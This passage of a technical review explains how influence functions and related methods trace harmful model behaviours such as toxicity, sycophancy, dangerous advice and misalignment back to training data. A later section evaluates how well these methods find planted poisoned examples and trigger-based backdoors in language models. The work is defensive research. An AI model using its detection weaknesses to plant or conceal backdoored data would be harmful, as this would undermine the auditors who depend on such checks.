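Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, and the queried reply is "Yes" followed by 30 tokens, each with a probability of 50%. Removing a training example lowers those 30 probabilities to 45%. The loss rises by 3.2, which is more than A's effect, but the example mainly affected how the model would continue after "Yes", a word it hardly ever writes in reply to this request.

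Conversely, a training example might make the model add "but always use axle stands" after it has approved the jack. This would make a dangerous reply safer, but the loss on a query that ends before the warning wouldn't reflect the change.

A researcher could test whether this gap explains the failed removals in Luo and colleagues' experiments by measuring the log-likelihood and the abstention rate in the same retrained models.

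### Repairing the target in IF-Guide

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested the usual approach on toxic language and then changed the target. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text. They first tried the model's own completions as queries, but these were too rarely toxic and too similar to one another. Instead, they took prompts and completions from a public benchmark, kept those that the classifier Detoxify marked as toxic, and averaged the gradients of their log-likelihoods. They used EK-FAC to score every training document against this average, then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

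Toxicity was measured by giving the model prompts that had not been used in the scoring and generating 25 short completions for each. The two measures were the worst score among the 25 and whether any completion crossed the threshold for toxic text. Removing up to 10% of the training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21% and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

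Coalson and colleagues noticed that the high-scoring documents often contained common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. They therefore built a second average gradient from harmless completions and subtracted it. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ became

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x_{ij}, \hat\theta),$$

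where $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-likelihood and $\ell(x_{ij}, \hat\theta)$ is the loss on that token. The target is now the difference between how probable the model finds toxic and harmless text. A fluent news article might score 5.0 for the toxic completions and 4.8 for the harmless ones because it teaches general English. An insulting comment might score 1.0 and 0.1. The original score ranks the article first, but after the subtraction the comment leads by 0.9 to 0.2.

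Scoring tokens separately also keeps one abusive sentence from being missed in a long, harmless document. Coalson and colleagues found that taking the highest-scoring tokens alone didn't work. They had to favour documents with many high-scoring tokens and include the token on either side of each one selected. They continued until they had selected 2% of all tokens.

Finally, they changed the training loss. If $T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document $i$, the new loss is

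$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the model doesn't learn to predict the selected tokens, though they still serve as context for later ones. With $\lambda = 1$, training lowers their probability. In influence-function terms, the selected tokens have a weight of 1 in ordinary training, 0 when $\lambda = 0$ and −1 when $\lambda = 1$.

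This makes it possible to separate token selection from the penalty. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M, a larger model in the same family. The filtering method substituted clean text for every document that Detoxify classified as toxic.

| Training method | Average worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 58% | 20.8 |
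| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.36 | 33% | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 |
| Selected tokens penalised ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.14 | 9% | 21.9 |

Ignoring the selected tokens accounts for about 60% of the fall in toxicity, and the penalty accounts for the rest. The result without the penalty is the fairer test of the scores, because an influence function describes what happens when training data loses weight. Ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved the worst toxicity, whereas removing up to 10% of the documents, chosen by the original score, had reduced toxicity by at most a tenth, although in a smaller model. The revised scores therefore seem to identify text that contributes to the behaviour.

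The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from subtracting the harmless completions, because the selection method also scored individual tokens, ranked documents in a new way and included neighbouring tokens. With the penalty in place, 9% of prompts produced a toxic completion when Coalson and colleagues included one neighbour on each side, compared with 43% when they included none and 45% when they included two. An auditor who had tried only one of the unsuccessful settings might have blamed the scores for the poor result.

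The penalty also works only within a narrow range. Lowering the tokens' weight from 1 to 0 reduced the worst toxicity by 0.27, but lowering it from 0 to −1 reduced it by only about 0.16, so the response was not proportional to the weight. Training became unstable when $\lambda$ exceeded 1, with the models repeating tokens endlessly and their toxicity scores rising above 0.8.

The full method, with the penalty, reduced the worst toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 in four models. Fluency suffered more in the bigger models. For example, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Scores computed with one model also worked for the others, and changing the scoring model altered the worst toxicity by at most 0.044. Reusing scores saves computation, but the fact that they transfer also suggests that they depend more on the text than on how a particular model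 learned from it.

Detoxify was used both to select the queries and to score the results, which favours the method. By its scores, the share of prompts that produced a toxic completion in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fell from 59% before the change to 6.5% after. The drop was smaller, from 56% to 23%, under a different classifier that was trained to recognise subtler toxicity such as stereotyping and was not used to select the queries.

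### Parameter distance and behaviour

A broader objection is that influence functions measure the wrong thing whatever target the auditor chooses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, an earlier paper by three of the researchers behind the science-question experiment. They argue that the scores rest on changes in a model's parameters, which need not reflect changes in its behaviour. They give this as the most fundamental reason for their poor results in detecting harmful training examples.

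Their evidence comes from fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on harmful examples, benign examples or a mixture. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, and how far apart the models were by the length of the difference between their parameter vectors, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$.

| Models compared | Difference in compliance (percentage points) | Parameter distance |
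|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

How far fine-tuning moved the original model did not predict compliance. Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved it equally far, but only the harmful examples removed its tendency to refuse.

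However, an influence score doesn't measure this distance. It multiplies the predicted change in the parameters by the gradient of the target:

$$f(\theta + \Delta\theta) - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f(\theta)^\top \Delta\theta = \lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and the change. If the gradient is (10, 0), a move of (0, 0.13) leaves the target unchanged, while an equally long move of (0.13, 0) raises it by 1.3. The table of distances leaves out the angle, so it can't show that influence scores fail. Li and colleagues include the gradient in their own formula for the score, but not in this comparison. A direct test would multiply each change in the parameters by the gradient of a target and compare the result with the change in compliance.

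The same answer applies to their observation that the parameters keep changing after validation performance has settled, because parameters can change a lot in directions that barely affect the target.

The objection is still partly right. The product of the gradient and the parameter change gives a linear prediction of the change in the target, which may be the log-likelihood of one fixed reply. This prediction is accurate only near the starting parameters, and fine-tuning that raises compliance from almost zero to 90% may move the model well outside that region.

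### When the right target is harder to predict

Experiments with image generators suggest that an auditor should not always choose the target closest to the behaviour of concern. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, studied models that create an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, such a model receives images with different amounts of added noise and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of these predictions.

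Mlodozeniec and colleagues wanted to know how removing training images would change the probability of generating a particular picture. In a copyright dispute, a court might ask whether the model would still have produced the picture without training on an artist's work. The probability is hard to calculate, so researchers often use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, which can't exceed the logarithm of the probability. The ELBO and the training loss combine the same prediction errors but weight the noise levels differently.

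They retrained the models on random halves of the data and compared the results with the predictions. The gradient of the training loss ranked changes in the ELBO more accurately than the gradient of the ELBO itself, even though the latter is the natural choice. It also did better at predicting changes in the log-probability. When they examined noise levels separately, the gradient of the error at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower level well, and sometimes better than the lower level's own gradient did.

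One possible reason is that the usual influence score ignores the target's curvature. A substitute target can rank examples better if it rises and falls with the intended target but changes more linearly.

A behaviour rate is a curved target because it flattens out near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model complies with one harmful prompt 99.9% of the time and with another 50%. If $c$ is the compliance rate, the log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, are 6.9 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Removing training example P lowers the first prompt's log-odds by 7, which cuts its rate to 48%. Removing example Q lowers the second prompt's log-odds by 1, which cuts its rate to 27%.

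| Example removed | Predicted fall in average rate (percentage points) | Actual fall in average rate (percentage points) | Fall in average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.35 | 26 | 3.5 |
| Q | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |

The auditor cares about the average rate itself, but its gradient ranks Q far ahead of P. At 99.9% the rate is almost flat, so its slope doesn't predict the large fall that follows. The log-odds are only a substitute for the rate, but they correctly rank P first. The log-likelihood of complying also flattens near 100%, so its gradient would rank Q first too.

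The clothing classifier behaved similarly. In logistic regression, the logit changes linearly with the parameters. When Li and colleagues increased the size of the training step, gradients continued to rank changes in the logit accurately, but their rankings of changes in the loss and the margin became less accurate.

The best target can also depend on how an auditor computes the scores. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, then used several methods to find those labels. Replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's detection score from 0.35 to 0.60, but lowered the score of LiSSA, an inverse-Hessian method, from 0.54 to 0.42. When they removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful and retrained, test accuracy improved by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 points when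 it used the loss.

Curvature doesn't fully explain the results for image generators. If distance from the trained parameters were the only problem, a smaller change to the data should make the correct gradient more accurate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore retrained models with the selected images at half weight instead of removing them. The correct gradients now failed completely at low noise levels. Gradients from higher noise levels gave stronger correlations, but with the opposite sign.

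The scores also predicted that removing images would raise the loss on a generated picture about as often as it would lower it, but in practice the loss nearly always rose. When the training set was large enough, the probability of generating a given picture hardly changed, whichever half of the data Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed. No choice of target can rank training images reliably when removing them makes almost no difference.

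These findings give an auditor of a language model only limited reason to trust the loss. In an image generator, the loss and the ELBO are closely related mathematically because they add up the same errors with different weights. The loss on one fixed reply is much less closely related to how often a language model complies, since a change of wording alone can change that loss.

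## How can the behaviour itself be made the target?

An auditor can ask the car assistant the jack question a hundred times and have a judge, usually another language model, mark each reply as dangerous or safe. The share of dangerous replies estimates the behaviour rate, but software can't differentiate it directly. With the same random draws, a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves all hundred replies unchanged, but occasionally it switches a token and changes a reply completely. The judge's mark doesn't provide a useful derivative either, because it is a fixed number attached to a finished text.

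Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model must learn from rewards for actions it has sampled. The standard solution works because the parameters affect the result only through the probabilities of the replies, which do have gradients.

### The reward-weighted gradient

Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for a reply $y$. Reinforcement learning calls this the reward, even when a high score means harm. The expected reward for a prompt $x$ is

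$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y).$$

If $R$ is 1 for a dangerous reply and 0 for any other, $J$ is the behaviour rate on that prompt. The sum covers every possible reply, which is far too many to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

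The right-hand side is an average over the model's own replies, so the auditor can estimate it by sampling. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The judge only has to score each reply, so it can be a language model, a person or a laboratory test.

Using $J$ as the target function gives

$$I_J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,I_y(z)\big],$$

where $I_y(z)$ is the ordinary influence score of training example $z$ on the log-likelihood of reply $y$. Existing tools can therefore compute the new score. They add up the replies' gradients, weighted by reward, and solve for the inverse Hessian once.

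Over a large enough sample, changes of wording that leave the behaviour rate alone cancel out.

### Subtracting the mean

With a small sample the cancellation is poor, but a simple correction helps. The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's replies is zero. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

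$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

$b$ is usually the mean reward on that prompt. Suppose a judge grades four replies to the jack question for danger, from 0 to 9. The last three columns give invented scores for the influence of three training examples on each reply's log-likelihood.

| Reply | Danger | Danger minus mean | Car manual | Paint-stripper conversation | Safety leaflet |
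|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a jack is enough on level ground." | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| "Yes, if the job is quick." | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| "Axle stands would be better." | 2 | −2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| "No. 'A jack is enough' is a deadly mistake." | 0 | −4 | 5 | −2 | 6 |

With the raw grades, the manual scores (8×5 + 6×6 + 2×6 + 0×5)/4 = 22 and the paint-stripper conversation scores 7, so the auditor would blame the manual. After subtracting the mean from each grade, the manual scores 0, the paint-stripper conversation 6 and the leaflet −7.5. The manual makes all four replies more probable because they share its vocabulary. This effect would average out over every reply the assistant could give, but it doesn't over four similar ones.

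Because the mean is computed from the same four replies, the corrected estimate is on average three quarters of the true value. This shrinks every training example's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Paulo and colleagues used this correction in their study of bad advice, subtracting each question's mean grade from the grades of its ten replies. They wanted the gradient to capture the difference between aligned and misaligned replies rather than what all replies have in common, such as being in English.

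### Task success as the target in CUPID

*CUPID* tests the reward-weighted gradient on robots. Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained robots to imitate human demonstrations. The training loss measures how closely a robot reproduces the demonstrated movements, but this poorly predicts whether it will finish a task, so they let the trained robot attempt the task several times and gave each attempt $\tau$ a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure.

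The probability of an attempt depends on the robot's choices and on how the world responds to them. Only the choices depend on the parameters, so the unknown physics drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A demonstration scores highly if it made the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

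Agia and colleagues used 100 attempts for each of three simulated tasks and 25 for each of three tasks with a real robot arm. They then removed low-scoring demonstrations, or chose high-scoring ones from a new batch, and retrained.

In one real task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, it had to pull the target out vertically so that the other wouldn't fall. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the simpler horizontal pull, and the robot learned to associate that movement with the background. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers used the scores to remove half of the demonstrations. A competing method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background that had triggered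 the wrong movement.

People had rated each demonstration in the simulated tasks. DemInf, a method that favours varied and predictable demonstrations, selected the ones they rated highest, but robots trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. The benefit depended on the task, and in one, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, so there was no bad data to remove.

Most surprisingly, CUPID helped in a task where the robot had failed every test attempt. The robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf, and had been trained on 80 demonstrations that slid the bin and 40 that lifted it into place. The test changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, but the robot always slid it. Retraining on data chosen by CUPID raised its success rate to between 84% and 88%. Subtracting the mean reward would have given every failed attempt a weight of zero, leaving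 nothing to rank by. With a reward of −1, the estimate instead points away from whatever the robot did. This direction is right on average, because the mean of $\nabla \log p$ over failed attempts is the gradient of the log-probability of failing. When success is very rare, however, this signal is weak and random variation between attempts can hide it. Having one dominant strategy to move away from probably helped here.

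These results are better evidence for the whole procedure than for the formula. The robots generated their movements by gradually removing noise, as image generators do, and scores based on the usual loss rarely identified relevant demonstrations. Agia and colleagues replaced both the log-likelihood and the training loss with the average squared size of the predicted noise. The derivation above doesn't justify this substitution.

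### Noisy samples and rare behaviour

The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts on the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. A language model may need far more samples, because some of the behaviours an auditor cares about are rare. If the car assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies, ten replies to a question will contain no example 99% of the time, and 440 replies will contain none 64% of the time. When dangerous replies appear, the relative error of the estimated gradient is at best about one over the square root of their number, so with four of them the error is at least roughly 50%.

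The auditor could draw replies from a model that misbehaves more often and multiply each reply's weight by $p_\theta(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the probability under that model. This keeps the average correct, but a few replies with large ratios can dominate it. Without the ratio, the target no longer measures the deployed assistant's behaviour.

Very common behaviour is also hard to trace. Near 99.9%, the rate changes so little that its gradient misses large effects, as with training examples P and Q in the previous section. Dividing a prompt's gradient by $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the behaviour rate, gives the gradient of the log-odds, which ranked P and Q correctly. But the auditor must estimate $c$ from the sample, and if all ten replies are dangerous, the estimate is 1 and the divisor is zero.

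*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the sample. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model write the code word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz". He then sampled replies from the trained model and tested whether their gradients could separate replies with the code word from replies without it. He adjusted for fluency and measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the code word scores above one without it. For one trained model the AUC was 0.62, which looked like a success. A fresh sample from the same model gave 0.53, which he couldn't distinguish from the chance level of 0.5.

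The same experiment gives a reason to prefer replies the model wrote itself. Nautiyal built one target by placing the code word at the start of a reply, and another from the places where the model had actually used it. He compared both with the gradient of the code word in the model's replies. Over three training runs, the cosine was between 0.11 and 0.30 for the real positions and between −0.11 and 0.00 for the invented one. An auditor who makes up a harmful reply may therefore get scores that have little to do with how the model misbehaves, or even have the wrong sign.

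### When the judge is wrong

A reward-weighted score traces whatever the judge rewards. Suppose the judge misreads the fourth reply about the jack, which quotes the dangerous claim to reject it, and gives it 8 instead of 0. The mean rises to 6 and the weights become 2, 0, −4 and 2. The safety leaflet's score rises from −7.5 to 2.5 and the paint-stripper conversation's score falls from 6 to 1.5, so the leaflet now ranks first because the judge misread one reply in four.

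If a judge scores every reply to a question too low by the same amount, subtracting the question's mean score removes the error. Errors that depend on a reply's content or style remain, and taking more samples makes the estimate more precise without removing them.

Two language models can make the same grading mistakes, so agreement between them is limited evidence that their grades are correct. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the grades of their judge, Qwen 3 32B, and those of GPT-4.1-mini. Even with agreement that high, an auditor also needs people to grade some of the replies, especially quotations, jokes, fiction and refusals that discuss the harm in detail.

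A judge can also measure a real property other than the target behaviour. Rosser and Lee graded their model's habits before and after fine-tuning. The earlier model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When they helped the earlier model start its answer or counted only usable answers, the difference between the models shrank for every habit and disappeared for some. An auditor using the original grades would have been tracing the model's ability to answer questions.

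### Concept Influence

An auditor can instead look for a measure of behaviour that is already differentiable. *BXRL* (2026) proposes this for attribution in reinforcement learning, but warns that such scores cover only the current round of training and miss how that round changes the data the model collects later. For a language model, one differentiable measure comes from its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that correlates with a trait such as malice, for example by averaging the activations on malicious replies and subtracting the average on ordinary ones.

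In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues used such a direction as the target. If $a(x;\theta)$ is the list of activations on a text $x$ at a chosen layer and $v$ is the direction, then the strength of the concept is $f_v(x;\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$. The score of a training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score predicts that more weight on $z$ would move the activations on $x$ further along $v$. The paper's formula omits the minus sign.

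The score no longer depends on the probability of each word in the reply, but the method still needs sampling and judging. The text $x$ is a reply from the fine-tuned model, chosen because a judge graded it highly for the trait.

### Projection difference and vector filter

Two simplifications avoid computing gradients. Let $M_x$ describe how the activations on $x$ change with the parameters, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_v = M_x^\top v$ and $\nabla \ell(z) = M_z^\top g_z$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

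$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M_x M_z^\top g_z.$$

Kowal and colleagues then also replace $M_x M_z^\top$ with the identity, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$. This expression no longer depends on the text $x$, which amounts to assuming that training on one text moves the activations on every other text in the same way.

The remaining factor, $-g_z$, is the direction in which training pushes the activations on the example. The projection difference estimates it by comparing the training reply $y$ with the reply $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $x_z$:

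$$v^\top\big[a(x_z, y) - a(x_z, y')\big].$$

This last step is a plausible rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the calculus. The vector filter goes further and drops the model's own reply, leaving $v^\top a(x_z, y)$.

Comparing each training reply with the model's own reply can change the ranking. Suppose one training prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training reply measures 5.0 along the direction for malice, and the model's own reply measures 4.8. Another prompt asks a medical question, for which the training reply measures 2.0 and the model's own reply 0.5. The vector filter ranks the speech first because it uses only the training reply's measurement. The projection difference is 1.5 for the medical advice and 0.2 for the speech, so it ranks the medical advice first, as the model has more to learn from it.

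Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the two slower methods also need.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence on the loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

### Filtering by concept

The main experiments used four fine-tuning datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each one, ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and retrained. A judge then graded the retrained models from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were.

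Concept Influence changed this grade more than loss-based influence did on all four datasets. The most striking result was for insecure code, where training on the full dataset gave a grade of about 1 but, according to the researchers' summary, training on only the most influential examples raised it to about 10. For sycophancy instead of evil, the projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice.

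The size of Concept Influence's advantage over ordinary influence functions is uncertain. Kowal and colleagues report in the body of the paper that it outperforms them, but in the abstract they call the two comparable. For the ordinary version, they used the loss on the one or five replies that the judge had graded highest for the trait. They didn't test a reward-weighted target that also included harmless replies, so a better loss-based target might have narrowed the gap.

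They also grouped the training data by topic to compare the methods. For a reply recommending violent revenge, loss-based influence pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The latter look more relevant, but the same group can contain both a history lesson that condemns slavery and a text that defends it. The retraining test is better evidence. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait more.

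The methods that need little compute worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made the model more evil, because a wrong sum contains nothing malicious to detect. Methods that use gradients worked better because they estimate how training on the sum would affect the model's answer to a different question.

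On ordinary data, the vector filter did best, though it needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil grade from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil grade of 0.8. A filter can recognise toxic conversations from the text alone.

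### Does the direction track the behaviour?

A direction for malice can respond to a villain's speech, a crime report or a refusal that explains the danger. It can also miss a change in behaviour, because a fixed direction registers only changes in the model's representation. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a target that can reflect both kinds of change. The method fits a simple formula that predicts from internal features when a model refuses, then estimates how a training step would change the formula's coefficients. The coefficients can change because the model represents the prompts differently, or because it refuses more or less often even when the representation stays similar.

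One way to check a direction is to add it to the activations while the model writes and see whether the behaviour appears. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied a version of OLMo 2 trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They built a direction from the difference between these harmful replies and refusals by the model from before this training. Adding the direction made the earlier model comply, but only when the formatting instruction was present, so the direction seemed specific to the behaviour.

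They then scored each of the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between its two replies matched this direction. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a gradient-based method or a language-model judge. However, both of those methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

A dataset with planted harmful examples allows a cleaner comparison. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, then retrained on the rest.

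| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Share of planted examples found | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Direction from the change during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge reading the examples | 97% | 0.0% |

The probe is a direction that a classifier learned from example replies with and without the behaviour. EK-FAC found slightly more of the planted advice than the direction from fine-tuning did, yet removing the data EK-FAC selected left twice as many misaligned replies as removing the data selected by that direction. The judge did best because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. But the probe and the judge were among the methods that generally failed on the model's broad habits.

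Goodfire's method also failed on a different behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Training OLMo 3 on about 260,000 preference pairs raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Removing up to 60,000 pairs, chosen by how closely they matched a direction for this behaviour, had little effect.

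The pairs did cause the behaviour. In about half of them, the preferred replies came from a large model that often gave way to users, and the rejected ones came from a small model that rarely did. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of the behaviour was 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies, it fell to 0.6%. They found no pair in which the preferred reply gave way to a user's false objection. Their explanation is that each pair contributes a little, so no small group stands out along the direction.

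## Can influence scores find poisoned examples?

A behaviour should be easier to trace when an attacker planted it, because attackers can usually add only a small number of training examples. In OLMo 3, by contrast, many preference pairs each made the model slightly more sycophantic. An auditor who has seen the model give one bad output uses it as the query and ranks the training set by influence, hoping that the poisoned examples come first. To test a method, researchers plant poisoned examples themselves and check where those examples rank. They measure precision, the share of selected examples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method selects.

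The procedure needs a bad output to start from, so an auditor who has never triggered the backdoor has no query.

### The negative results of 2024

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful replies mixed with ordinary instructions. For each harmful query, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. They compared four methods: gradient similarity; LiSSA and the faster DataInf, which both approximate the inverse Hessian; and representation similarity, which uses no gradients and compares the model's activations on the query and the training example. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful example first for Llama 2.

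| Method | 20 harmful of 40 | 20 harmful of 80 | 20 harmful of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 8% |

With 250 examples, all three gradient-based methods scored below the roughly 8% expected from random choice, so something other than noise was pushing ordinary examples to the top. For a query about insider trading, LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first, and DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first. Representation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft first.

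Ranking one harmful example first is easier than finding all of them. The top 20 examples ranked by representation similarity included about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral. The top 20 from the other methods included between 10% and 14%.

Li and colleagues also trained models with one, three or five backdoor triggers, and counted a result as correct only if the top-ranked example had the same trigger as the query. The gradient-based methods were correct for 72–82% of queries with one trigger, 31–52% with three and 16–43% with five, while representation similarity stayed above 95%. This scoring rule may explain part of the gradient-based methods' decline. A method that recognised poisoned examples but couldn't tell equally common triggers apart would be correct a third of the time with three triggers and a fifth of the time with five, even though any poisoned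 example it found would help an auditor clean the data.

LiSSA performed much like gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Li and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model's Hessian is flat in most directions, so damping makes its inverse resemble a multiple of the identity matrix. But training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions. With damping of 0.1, the inverse multiplies a gradient's component in a flat direction by 10 and its component in a direction with curvature 4 by about 0.24. The curvature correction becomes negligible only when the damping is much larger than the curvature in the directions where the gradients lie. If the damping was that large here, the experiment mostly tested gradient similarity.

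### Representation gradient tracing

A year later, the same team reported almost perfect detection with a different method. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each text by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first list, $a$, contains the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The second, $g$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply, which shows how they would have to change to make that reply more probable. Representation gradient tracing, or RepT, joins the two lists and compares training example $z$ with query $q$ by their cosine:

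$$\text{score}(z) = \cos\big([a_z, g_z],\,[a_q, g_q]\big).$$

They tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One training set contained 250 harmful replies among 5,000 examples, and another contained 250 examples with a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the reply. The table shows what percentage of each method's highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as a range over the three models. A random ranking would give 5%.

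| Method | Harmful replies, top 10 | Harmful replies, top 250 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0–4 | 10–23 | 4–6 |
| DataInf | 0–4 | 3–12 | 5–6 |
| TracIn | 4–34 | 13–21 | 5–7 |
| TracIn, normalised | 64–92 | 19–24 | 5–7 |
| LESS | 90–98 | 24–29 | 5–8 |
| RepT | 99–100 | 97–99 | 100 |

LESS measures gradient similarity with cosines, after adjusting the training gradients using the optimiser's record of earlier gradients. It ranked harmful replies at the top of the list but missed more than 70% of them. Every gradient-based method performed close to chance on the backdoor.

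Influence functions did better at finding false facts. The researchers planted 100 texts that gave sodium's symbol instead of silver's among 900 ordinary ones. The planted texts made up 76–98% of the top 10 texts ranked by influence functions and 35–43% of the top 100. When RepT ranked the texts, they made up 94–98% of the top 100. RepT took about 22 minutes to process the data for Llama 2, compared with 20 hours for the influence function.

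RepT's score measures resemblance inside the model and doesn't predict what removing an example would do. The researchers did not retrain any model without the examples it found. The backdoor test was also easy in one respect, because every training example with the trigger was poisoned. Once the auditor had a query containing the trigger, which was an odd string, a text search for it would have found all 250 poisoned examples.

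For the backdoor experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues included 500 harmless examples with the trigger alongside 500 harmful ones, so a method that only recognised the trigger couldn't tell the two groups apart. Gradient-based scores might still separate them if the target is narrow enough.

### Why well-fitted examples score low

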